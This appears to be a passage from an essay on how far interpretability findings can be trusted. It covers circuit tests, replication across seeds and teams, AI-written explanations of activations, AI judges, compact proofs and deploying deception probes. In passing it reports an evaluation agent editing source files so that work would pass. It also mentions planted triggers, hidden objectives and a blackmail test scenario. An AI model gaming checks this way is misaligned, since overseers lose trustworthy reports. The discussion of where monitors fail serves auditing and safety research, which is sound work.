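Wang and colleagues tested a prediction about GPT-2 Small. If the model finds the right name by ruling out whichever name occurs twice, then repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. They repeated the right name by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last part of the prompt, and the share of cases where the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name, John, the share was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the rise. This is good evidence that the model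 relies on repetition, but weaker evidence for the circuit of 26 heads, because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, people could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

Researchers can also find a circuit using one kind of sentence and test it on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this in GPT-2 with edge attribution patching. A circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. The circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85, so the first circuit's drop is weak evidence of a failure to generalise. A circuit's score on new inputs means little unless the circuit also does well on the inputs used to find it.

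### Formal tests of a circuit

A faithfulness of 87% sounds high, but readers need something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round.
- **Independence:** once researchers have knocked out the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
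- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, researchers add random paths to the circuit.

Two networks compiled with Tracr passed all three tests, but the name-finding circuit failed them all. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness, and the rest of the model still contained information about the task after they knocked out the circuit.

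A circuit can fail the equivalence test without being much worse than the model. The test counts how often the circuit does worse, not how much worse, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every sentence fails completely. Passing the equivalence or independence test can also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes if the researchers fail to detect a problem, which is easy with a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass.

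Shi and colleagues also found that the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So the circuit is not an arbitrary piece of GPT-2 Small, even though it includes connections it doesn't need and leaves out some that the model uses. When they ablated by replacing activations with ones from altered sentences, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, so the amount of damage is a poor measure of how much of the mechanism someone has found.

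### Guarantees that survive searching

Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good. This makes ordinary error margins misleading. A 95% margin has a 5% chance of being wrong if someone looks once, at a point fixed in advance, but the chance that it is wrong at some point grows with every look. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity solves this by dividing the permitted error δ among all possible looks. The look after run *n* gets

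δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

and these shares add up to exactly δ, however long the experiment continues. The cost is a wider margin. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin after 2,000 runs is about 0.030 if the researcher looks only then, and 0.070 if she may look after every run. Asiaee also used a more efficient method that takes account of how much the scores actually vary, which reduced the margin to about 0.005.

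The method also lets researchers look for failures. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 1% of those the claim covers, but a researcher uses it in 10% of her runs because she suspects it will produce failures. If she gives each of these results a tenth of the usual weight, the average still estimates the original quantity. If she compares 20 circuits and reports the best, she can divide the permitted error among them, as with any large set of tests.

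Asiaee tested this on GPT-2 Small by copying the normal activations of 13 attention heads into runs on altered sentences. It took 102 runs to establish that the copied activations restored at least 90% of the preference for the right name, and 357 runs to establish at least 95%. With the simpler method, establishing 90% took 1,875 runs, and 2,000 were not enough for 95%.

The three name movers alone also reached the 90% mark, so an auditor can't tell from the guarantee whether three heads or thirteen better explain how the model finds the name.

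## Repeating the result with other settings, methods and teams

A guarantee from one experiment holds only for the choices made in it, such as the sentences, the kind of ablation and the attention heads tested. To find out how much a finding depends on those choices, researchers can change them, try another method, or have a different team repeat the work. If the finding holds up, an auditor has more reason to believe it, but how much more depends on what the repeats had in common.

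### Robustness analysis and its weak point

The biologist Richard Levins recommended this kind of check in 1966. Every mathematical model of an animal population leaves things out, so a surprising result may come from a simplification rather than the biology. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share one biological assumption. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification.

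Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described a long tradition of establishing things by several means at once. He began with Charles Peirce's remark that reasoning should be like a cable of many thin fibres rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link and becomes more likely to fail with each link added. Extra fibres make a cable safer. If any one of four fibres can carry the weight, and each has an independent 10% chance of snapping, the chance that all four snap is 1 in 10,000.

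Michael Weisberg later divided the method into steps, which Durán and Formanek apply to simulations. Researchers examine a varied group of models for a shared result, then look for the common structure that produces it. They can then conclude that if a system has this structure, it will show the result, other things being equal. They still have to find out whether the real system has the structure.

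Durán and Formanek's example is *Comparing large-scale computational approaches to epidemic modeling* (Ajelli, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2010), which compares two simulations of a hypothetical flu pandemic reaching Italy. One model simulated individuals and the other simulated areas. Their predicted peaks were most often two to four days apart, but their predictions of the epidemic's size differed more. In the mildest scenario, the area model predicted that 36% of the population would catch the disease, and the individual model predicted 26%. *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease* describes a similar gap between another pair of models.

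Shared assumptions make the agreement on timing less impressive. Both models used the same infectiousness, the same two-day delay before an infected person can infect others and the same three-day infectious period, which largely determine how fast an epidemic grows. The model with areas also provided the arrivals of infected travellers in Italy that the other model used. The comparison therefore shows that the timing hardly depends on how modellers represent contacts between people. It can't show that the timing is right, and Ajelli and colleagues deliberately left real data out of it. Durán and Formanek go too far when they take the agreement as evidence about the actual timing of the epidemic, because the epidemic was hypothetical.

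Climate scientists have the same difficulty. Dozens of models project future warming, but modelling groups share code and use similar simplified formulas for clouds, so agreement among ten models may be much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two tests each give the wrong answer with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

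chance that both are wrong = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two tests each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 12% of the time. When two such correlated tests agree on a yes-or-no question, they are wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for independent tests and 20% for a single test. More tests of the same kind may add very little. If the correlation arises because all the tests give the same answer for the same reason in half of all cases, even ten tests will all be wrong together about 10% of the time.

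In 2010, Jaakko Kuorikoski and colleagues defended robustness analysis with an argument that relies on models being independent. *The epistemic value of independent lies* replies that models can't be independent in the sense the argument needs, and that a revised version of the argument also fails in most cases, if not all. Interpretability researchers don't have to settle the general question, because they can measure how correlated their tools' errors are. They can run two tools on networks with planted mechanisms and count how often both miss the same one.

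### A different random seed

The smallest change a researcher can make to a sparse autoencoder is to the random seed, which sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a matched pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the directions that detect them and in the directions that rebuild the activations from them.

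Autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while those with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Autoencoders with more features shared a smaller proportion of them, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders trained with the standard penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of active features.

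A feature with a convincing label may still be missing from an autoencoder trained with a different seed. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. Its match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.10 and responded to something else. So if a researcher reports finding no feature for deception, an auditor should ask how many seeds she tried.

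Gerasimov and colleagues are less pessimistic about the same problem. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in hardly any. Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

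Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Two accurate maps of the same field can likewise use different axes, because the mapmaker chooses them. A finding about a whole region of activation space may therefore be replicated even when a finding about one feature in it is not. Ignoring the unstable features would still be risky. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and a dangerous behaviour might also be too rare to affect average performance much.

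### Different sentences and different ablations

Circuits also change when researchers repeat the search on resampled data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular sample. They built new datasets by drawing inputs at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again in each one. They did this 100 times for each of three tasks in each of three models. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one, which gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have that score if they shared about 72.

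The sampled inputs matter because a component's effect varies from one input to the next. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Changing the settings could have an even greater effect. In one task, a version of Llama with about a billion weights had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the sentence. Two searches for a circuit used the same basic method, but they combined scores across inputs in different ways and replaced activations with different values. One found a circuit of 28 connections and the other a circuit of 10. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs, yet the two shared only three connections.

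Some of this instability comes from comparing bad circuits. On the task of finding the right name, every circuit from this Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of sentences, so nobody should have believed any of them. Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability doesn't prove the question is non-identifiable, since a larger sample or a better approximation might reduce it.

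Researchers disagree somewhat about how bad the problem is. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say that circuits found with the same family of methods are highly stable across resampled data. The difference may be because their software scores whole components, such as attention heads, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared the connections between components, which can differ even when two circuits use the same heads.

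In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices involved in testing a circuit by ablation and found that seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. With other reasonable choices, the name-finding circuit's score of 87% could have been above 100% or below 0%.

One of their examples suggests that such disagreements aren't always a sign of unreliability. They studied a small network, compiled from a program, that computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same whatever the text. The connection therefore seems unnecessary when its signal is replaced with the signal from another text, since nothing changes, but essential when the signal is set to zero, since the position information is lost. An earlier study had marked down three search methods because they used or approximated replacement,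 while its answer key was based on zeroing. With an answer key based on replacement and connection-level versions of the methods, all three found the circuit perfectly.

The two kinds of ablation measured different things about the network, so there was no reason to expect the same result. An auditor only needs a finding to hold under changes that leave her question the same.

### Different ways of comparing circuits

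Researchers who agree on how to find circuits can still disagree on whether two circuits match. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained networks to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They then asked whether an ordinary network and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero used the same circuit.

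When Sheng and Fu compared the ten most important attention heads in each network, the overlap was 0.666 on the scale that Méloux and colleagues used, the score for two lists that share eight of their ten heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick heads with the same numbers in both networks. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A researcher who hadn't checked the ties could have reported a shared mechanism when most of the overlap came from how the heads were numbered.

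High overlap can also arise by chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same network and compared groups of connections, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80. In the network with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest treating a circuit as stable if its average overlap is above 0.8, but these random scores are a problem for that threshold. The same overlap could be strong evidence when a search picks 30 connections out of 30,000 and almost worthless when there are few groups to choose from, so researchers should also report the overlap that random selection would give.

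Some of Sheng and Fu's less detailed results held up better. They ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or changed how they represented attention. In one network, they also removed components that appeared in the circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. It is reasonable to believe that the network needs extra components to combine rules, even if one doubts that anyone has the exact list.

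Using several search methods would be a stronger check if the methods differed more. Seth and colleagues' software makes it easy to run thirteen methods on the same task, but ten are variants of edge attribution patching. If one of those ten agrees with a method that removes connections one by one, that is better evidence than agreement among all ten.

### Different teams

Another team can repeat a study by running the original code or by designing new experiments. Running the code can expose bugs and places where the code differs from the paper, but the second team keeps most of the first team's assumptions. New experiments take longer but are a more independent test.

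Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code, and tried it on 30 pieces of work, ten by people and the rest by AI agents. Over 90% had at least one failure of reproducibility, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. One AI-produced study reported a correlation of 0.66 for how well a circuit matched the model. The rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which a reviewer could not have learned from the report alone. Among the repositories published by people, one lacked the scripts for two evaluations described in the paper, and another contained a notebook file that wouldn't open.

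The 90% figure includes failures such as missing software packages and needlessly repeated code, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false. A piece of work also failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. The human judgements behind the comparison are limited too, since three of the paper's own authors made them and only one examined each piece of work. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 others that they had missed. In early trials the agent sometimes edited the source files so that the work would pass, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

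When two studies disagree and both have working code, running the code can't resolve the disagreement. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Two teams studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as ways of reordering five objects. Their peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, gave conflicting accounts of the algorithm. In 2025, a third team found that each account was partly right and that differences in experimental method had prevented a direct comparison. If two competent teams can each be partly wrong about networks this small, an auditor shouldn't put much weight on a single team's explanation of a large one.

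Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers. They also propose tracking which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. This would especially help auditors judge agreement between papers, because they could see whether five supporting papers all used the same autoencoder or the same 15 sentence templates. Both ideas are still only proposals, and Lan and colleagues warn that a study can pass a checklist without being sound.

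### The record on practical tasks

Practical tasks depend much less on the field's own assumptions, because people can score the results without agreeing on what a feature is. In 2025, sparse autoencoders did badly on several of these tasks. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on more than 100 datasets, using either autoencoder features or the model's ordinary activations. The features gave no consistent advantage, even in difficult conditions where they might have helped, such as very few examples or wrong labels. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of detecting concepts and steering models. Prompting worked best for steering, and the difference between average activations worked best for detecting concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and made research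 on autoencoders a lower priority.

These results are evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against interpretability, because the methods that did best at detection also read the model's activations. Lan and colleagues list hallucination detection among the field's practical successes, citing Oscar Obeso and colleagues (2025), who trained probes to flag names, dates and citations that a model had invented. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes ranked an invented item above a genuine one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for a method that needs more computation and compares the meanings of several sampled answers.

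In all these tasks, somebody knew what to look for and could label examples of it, which favours probes. Sparse autoencoders might still be worth using when an auditor doesn't know what is wrong with a model, but newer evidence on this is mixed. In the 2026 tests on models with planted behaviours, an autoencoder helped an AI investigator find one hidden attitude that conversation alone usually missed, but varied prompts from another language model worked better.

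Researchers are more likely to write up successes than failures, so the published record probably makes every tool look better than it is. Success on a task also supports only the kind of claim that the task tests. For example, there is some reason to trust Obeso's probes to detect invented citations, but their accuracy is not evidence about how the model comes to invent them.

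## When AI systems do the interpreting

Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and labelling them at one a minute would take a person 57 years without a break. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels, and also to describe activations in plain language and run whole investigations. An auditor who relies on this work is also trusting the model that did it, which no human can fully survey either.

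### Scoring a label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated labelling in 2023 for individual neurons in GPT-2, and other researchers then adapted the method to sparse autoencoders. It has three steps:

1. Researchers run the target model on a large body of text and collect the passages in which each feature is most active.
2. A language model reads some of these passages and describes what they have in common.
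3. A language model that sees only the description predicts how active the feature will be on new text, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations.

Suppose the description is "words about sailing" and the new text is "The ship left the harbour".

| Word | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| ship | 8 | 10 |
| left | 2 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
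| harbour | 10 | 10 |

The score is the correlation between the two columns, which both average 4. Subtract 4 from every number, multiply the two results for each word, and add up the products to get 100. The squared results add up to 88 for the real activations and 120 for the predicted ones, so

score = 100 / √(88 × 120) = 0.97

A perfect score is 1, but the description "nouns" would lead to the same predictions for this sentence and get the same score. A sentence about a cook burning soup would separate the two descriptions, if the test happened to include one. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Bills and colleagues knew about this problem. The score can't distinguish a description of what a neuron responds to from a description of something correlated with it, so a description that scores well may fail on different text.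 Joshi and colleagues add that even an accurate description predicts when a feature is active but doesn't show what the feature contributes to the model's output.

In a test that takes less compute, a language model reads a mix of passages and picks the ones where the feature should be active. Even if the model correctly classifies 90% of the passages that activate the feature and 90% of those that don't, most of its picks from ordinary text will be wrong when the feature is rare. If the feature is active in only one in 1,000 ordinary passages, fewer than 1% of those picks will activate it.

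### Descriptions of activations in plain language

Some newer tools do not use a dictionary of features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as what language a text is in. Researchers usually make an oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. They train it partly on activations from conversations where they already know the answers.

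A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text without needing a question about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced Anthropic's version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. The main training rewards the verbaliser for text that makes the reconstruction more accurate. Both copies are first trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, because the verbaliser produced nonsense without this step. After this initial training, the pair typically explained 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and the main training raised this to between 60 and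 80%.

These tools have already produced useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message mentioned vodka, and well before the model replied in Russian. Researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. An AI agent with the same kind of tool also discovered the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game without seeing the training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders could not do this reliably.

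The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and longer training didn't make these less common. Deleting a true statement usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Oracles have similar faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by around 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up story about memorable brand names.

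The tools are also slow. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so researchers often sample positions from long transcripts. In a test that tempted Claude to blackmail an engineer, sampling 50 positions per transcript often failed to detect Claude's suspicion that it was being tested, even when Claude had stated it openly.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

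An interpreter might also recover the nearby text from the activations and then reason about that. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. An auditor would then get another interpretation of the transcript rather than a reading of the model's internal state. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), earlier work showed that a model could solve the existing tests from the transcript alone, and that verbalisers often report their own knowledge rather than the target model's.

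Text inversion can't explain everything, though. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge when a book was written, or a writer's age or native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Descriptions of their activations named the word at 14 to 27% of positions.

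Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training can make the tool worse for auditing. As the reconstructions kept improving, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a prompt edit would change the model's behaviour.

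Šekrst and Geld explain why good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state is active on words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry" to find the right activations, so the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers began training an autoencoder with deliberately bad guesses, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. After training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The model was small, and an implausible statement about a model's internals isn't certain to be false. Still, good reconstruction alone isn't enough reason to believe a description.

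Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, changing even numbers from rewarded to penalised, then converted the change back into activations and added it to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the state affects the model's choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions might respond in the same way.

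### Agents that run investigations

An AI agent can also plan the experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small networks with known circuits. For each component, the agent looked at the activations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the proposal by ablation or patching. If the test failed, it proposed another role.

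The highest scores among four language models were 79% for choosing a component's role from five categories and 83% for saying what the whole network did. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The agent's written descriptions of components were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 meant partly correct and 1 meant correct. The stronger models usually proposed ideas that fitted their observations, but they more often went wrong when testing those ideas, because their plans were incomplete or their code crashed. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models probably write more reliable code, but that won't help if they choose the wrong test.

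Agents are harder to evaluate on ordinary models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits. The agent used about 14 tool calls per component, yet it did no better overall than a single prompt containing ready-made experimental results. Claude Opus 4.1, which both methods used, could also list the heads in the name-finding circuit from memory, so an explanation might match the published one without being based on the experiments.

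When an AI agent's explanation of a model component doesn't match the published one, the published one may be wrong. For example, researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. An agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and in a wider check on 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

### Shared blind spots and fluent mistakes

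If the interpreter is a copy of the target model, there may be things that neither can describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a planted trigger might be unable to put the trigger into words, even if other tools can detect it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor who asks such an oracle about one of those concepts could get a reassuring answer even if the concept is present in the activations.

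A different model may be a better interpreter, but different models can share biases. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' choices of what to study next with those of human researchers. Several models departed from the human choices in some of the same ways. If three AI judges approve a finding, their agreement may therefore be much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

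People also tend to take a clear explanation as a sign that the speaker understands the subject. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether this inference holds for language models by having them improve compiled programs and adjust training settings. The models could observe little of what determined the result in the compiler task, and their changes often worked while their explanations were wrong. Their explanations of training settings were often right, but the changes failed. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. The study covers only two kinds of task, but it gives an auditor good reason to ignore how convincing a description sounds.

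### AI judges of safety research

AI judges do quite well when they are given the right answer. Khan and colleagues had two language models compare the agent's explanations with the correct ones, and used the lower of the two scores. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, these scores agreed with people's at 0.76 for components and 0.80 for whole networks.

Judging research without an answer key is much harder. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Coin flips would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests, so the best model barely beat chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two other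 models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

More capable models aren't necessarily better judges of research. Judging a finished study may be easier than judging a proposal, because the judge can rerun the code. An auditor can also catch some unreliable judgements by asking the same question twice, with the options swapped the second time. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that swapping two options changes many models' answers, and it counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders.

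### A proof that nobody has read

Adding another AI judge makes the chain of trust longer without ending it. Mathematicians can end it with machine-checked proofs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than five years to read at ten seconds a line, day and night. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

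Mathematicians can trust the result because a small program, Lean's kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody has to know how Claude found a step or whether it understood the argument. People can inspect the kernel or write a second checker. They still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, but these checks are far shorter than the proof. As with the four-colour theorem, a certificate shows that the result is true without necessarily explaining why.

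### Compact proofs of model performance

The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a compact proof, which uses an explanation of a network to prove how well the network performs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a level of performance that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good proof is short and guarantees a level close to the network's actual performance.

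In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all. This proof requires no understanding of the network, but it is very long.

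The researchers found that the head pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number n gets about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1. They used this knowledge to write shorter proofs.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
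| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on every input that has 40 as its largest number, 25 as its last, and otherwise only 12s or only 7s, it must also be right on this input, which mixes them. The computer therefore doesn't need to check the mixed input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter, while lowering the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

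The shortest proof in the table also uses the fact that the head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest. It assumes the worst about what the head copies from those numbers instead of examining each one separately. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

A poor explanation makes the guarantee weaker but can't make it false, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. An untrusted AI system could therefore supply the explanation. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually closer to a network's true accuracy when the network matched the explanation better.

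### Why the method hasn't reached large models

Worst-case assumptions become very expensive in deep networks. Suppose each layer can at most double an existing error and adds 0.01 of its own. After 12 layers, the proof has to allow for an error of

0.01 × (2¹² − 1) ≈ 41

even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they cancel. If so, better interpretability wouldn't necessarily lead to short proofs.

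People also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The method was tested on a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories and is just over a quarter the size of GPT-2 Small. It gave informative guarantees only within a single MLP layer. For the whole model, the possible error was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

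Narrower guarantees are possible for larger networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies where an attention head in a pretrained transformer attends as the input varies within set limits. Such a certificate would support the claim that a head keeps attending to the same word, but not a claim about what the head does with that word.

Most findings are also too loosely stated to prove. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, unlike "this feature represents deception". Researchers could define deception as a particular label on a particular set of texts and prove claims about that label, but people would still have to judge whether the definition matched what they meant by the word.

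### What people can check by hand

Without a formal checker, people can still examine samples of an AI interpreter's work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to decide which descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model agreed with them 97% of the time. This agreement is good evidence that the language model read the descriptions correctly, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions were true.

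Random samples are best for estimating how common errors are. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen labels against new text and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong. But if a single feature out of 10,000 matters for safety and its label is wrong, the sample has only a 3% chance of including it. She should therefore also check every label that the study's conclusion depends on, and intervene on those features in the target model. A conclusion that no dangerous feature exists depends on all 10,000 labels, which are too many to check by hand. In that case, she can mix in some features from a model with a planted behaviour and count how many the AI interpreter misses.

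## Relying on a finding in deployment and safety decisions

Auditors check findings to inform decisions such as whether to release a model or what to let it do. By the time somebody decides, people may be using the model in conditions that no researcher tested. Engineers face the same difficulty with simulations, so they distinguish between the conditions in which they compared a simulation with measurements and the conditions in which they intend to use it.

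Suppose an engineer simulates liquid flowing through a tube in a blood pump. At low speeds the flow is smooth, and doubling the speed doubles the pressure needed to drive it. At higher speeds the flow becomes turbulent, and doubling the speed more than triples the pressure. A simulation that assumes smooth flow could match every measurement at low speeds and still be badly wrong at high ones. More measurements at low speeds wouldn't reveal the problem, but engineers can anticipate it by calculating the Reynolds number, which combines the speed, the width of the tube, and the liquid's density and viscosity. In a pipe, turbulence usually begins at a Reynolds number somewhere above 2,300.

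Interpretability researchers can list how new prompts differ from the ones they tested, but they rarely know which differences matter. Testing on fresh examples isn't enough if they share the limits of the old ones. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* describes a network that was better than dermatologists at distinguishing melanoma from healthy moles in photographs it had never seen, but was accurate only on white skin because its training data was biased.

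### What changes between the study and the use

Researchers might train a probe to detect deception and test it on short English conversations. A company might then want to use it to monitor an AI agent that works alone for hours.

The inputs are now much longer, which alone changes the error rates. If the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a 500-token answer. In an agent's transcript of 100,000 tokens, it will raise about 100. The company can raise the score at which a token counts as deceptive, but then the probe will miss more deception than it did in the study.

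The company will probably also train the model further, and the new weights may represent deception along a different direction. The probe will still produce scores, and they may look normal. Anyone who kept the labelled conversations can quickly repeat the original test on the updated model. The test is also worth repeating if the company compresses the model to make it cheaper to run.

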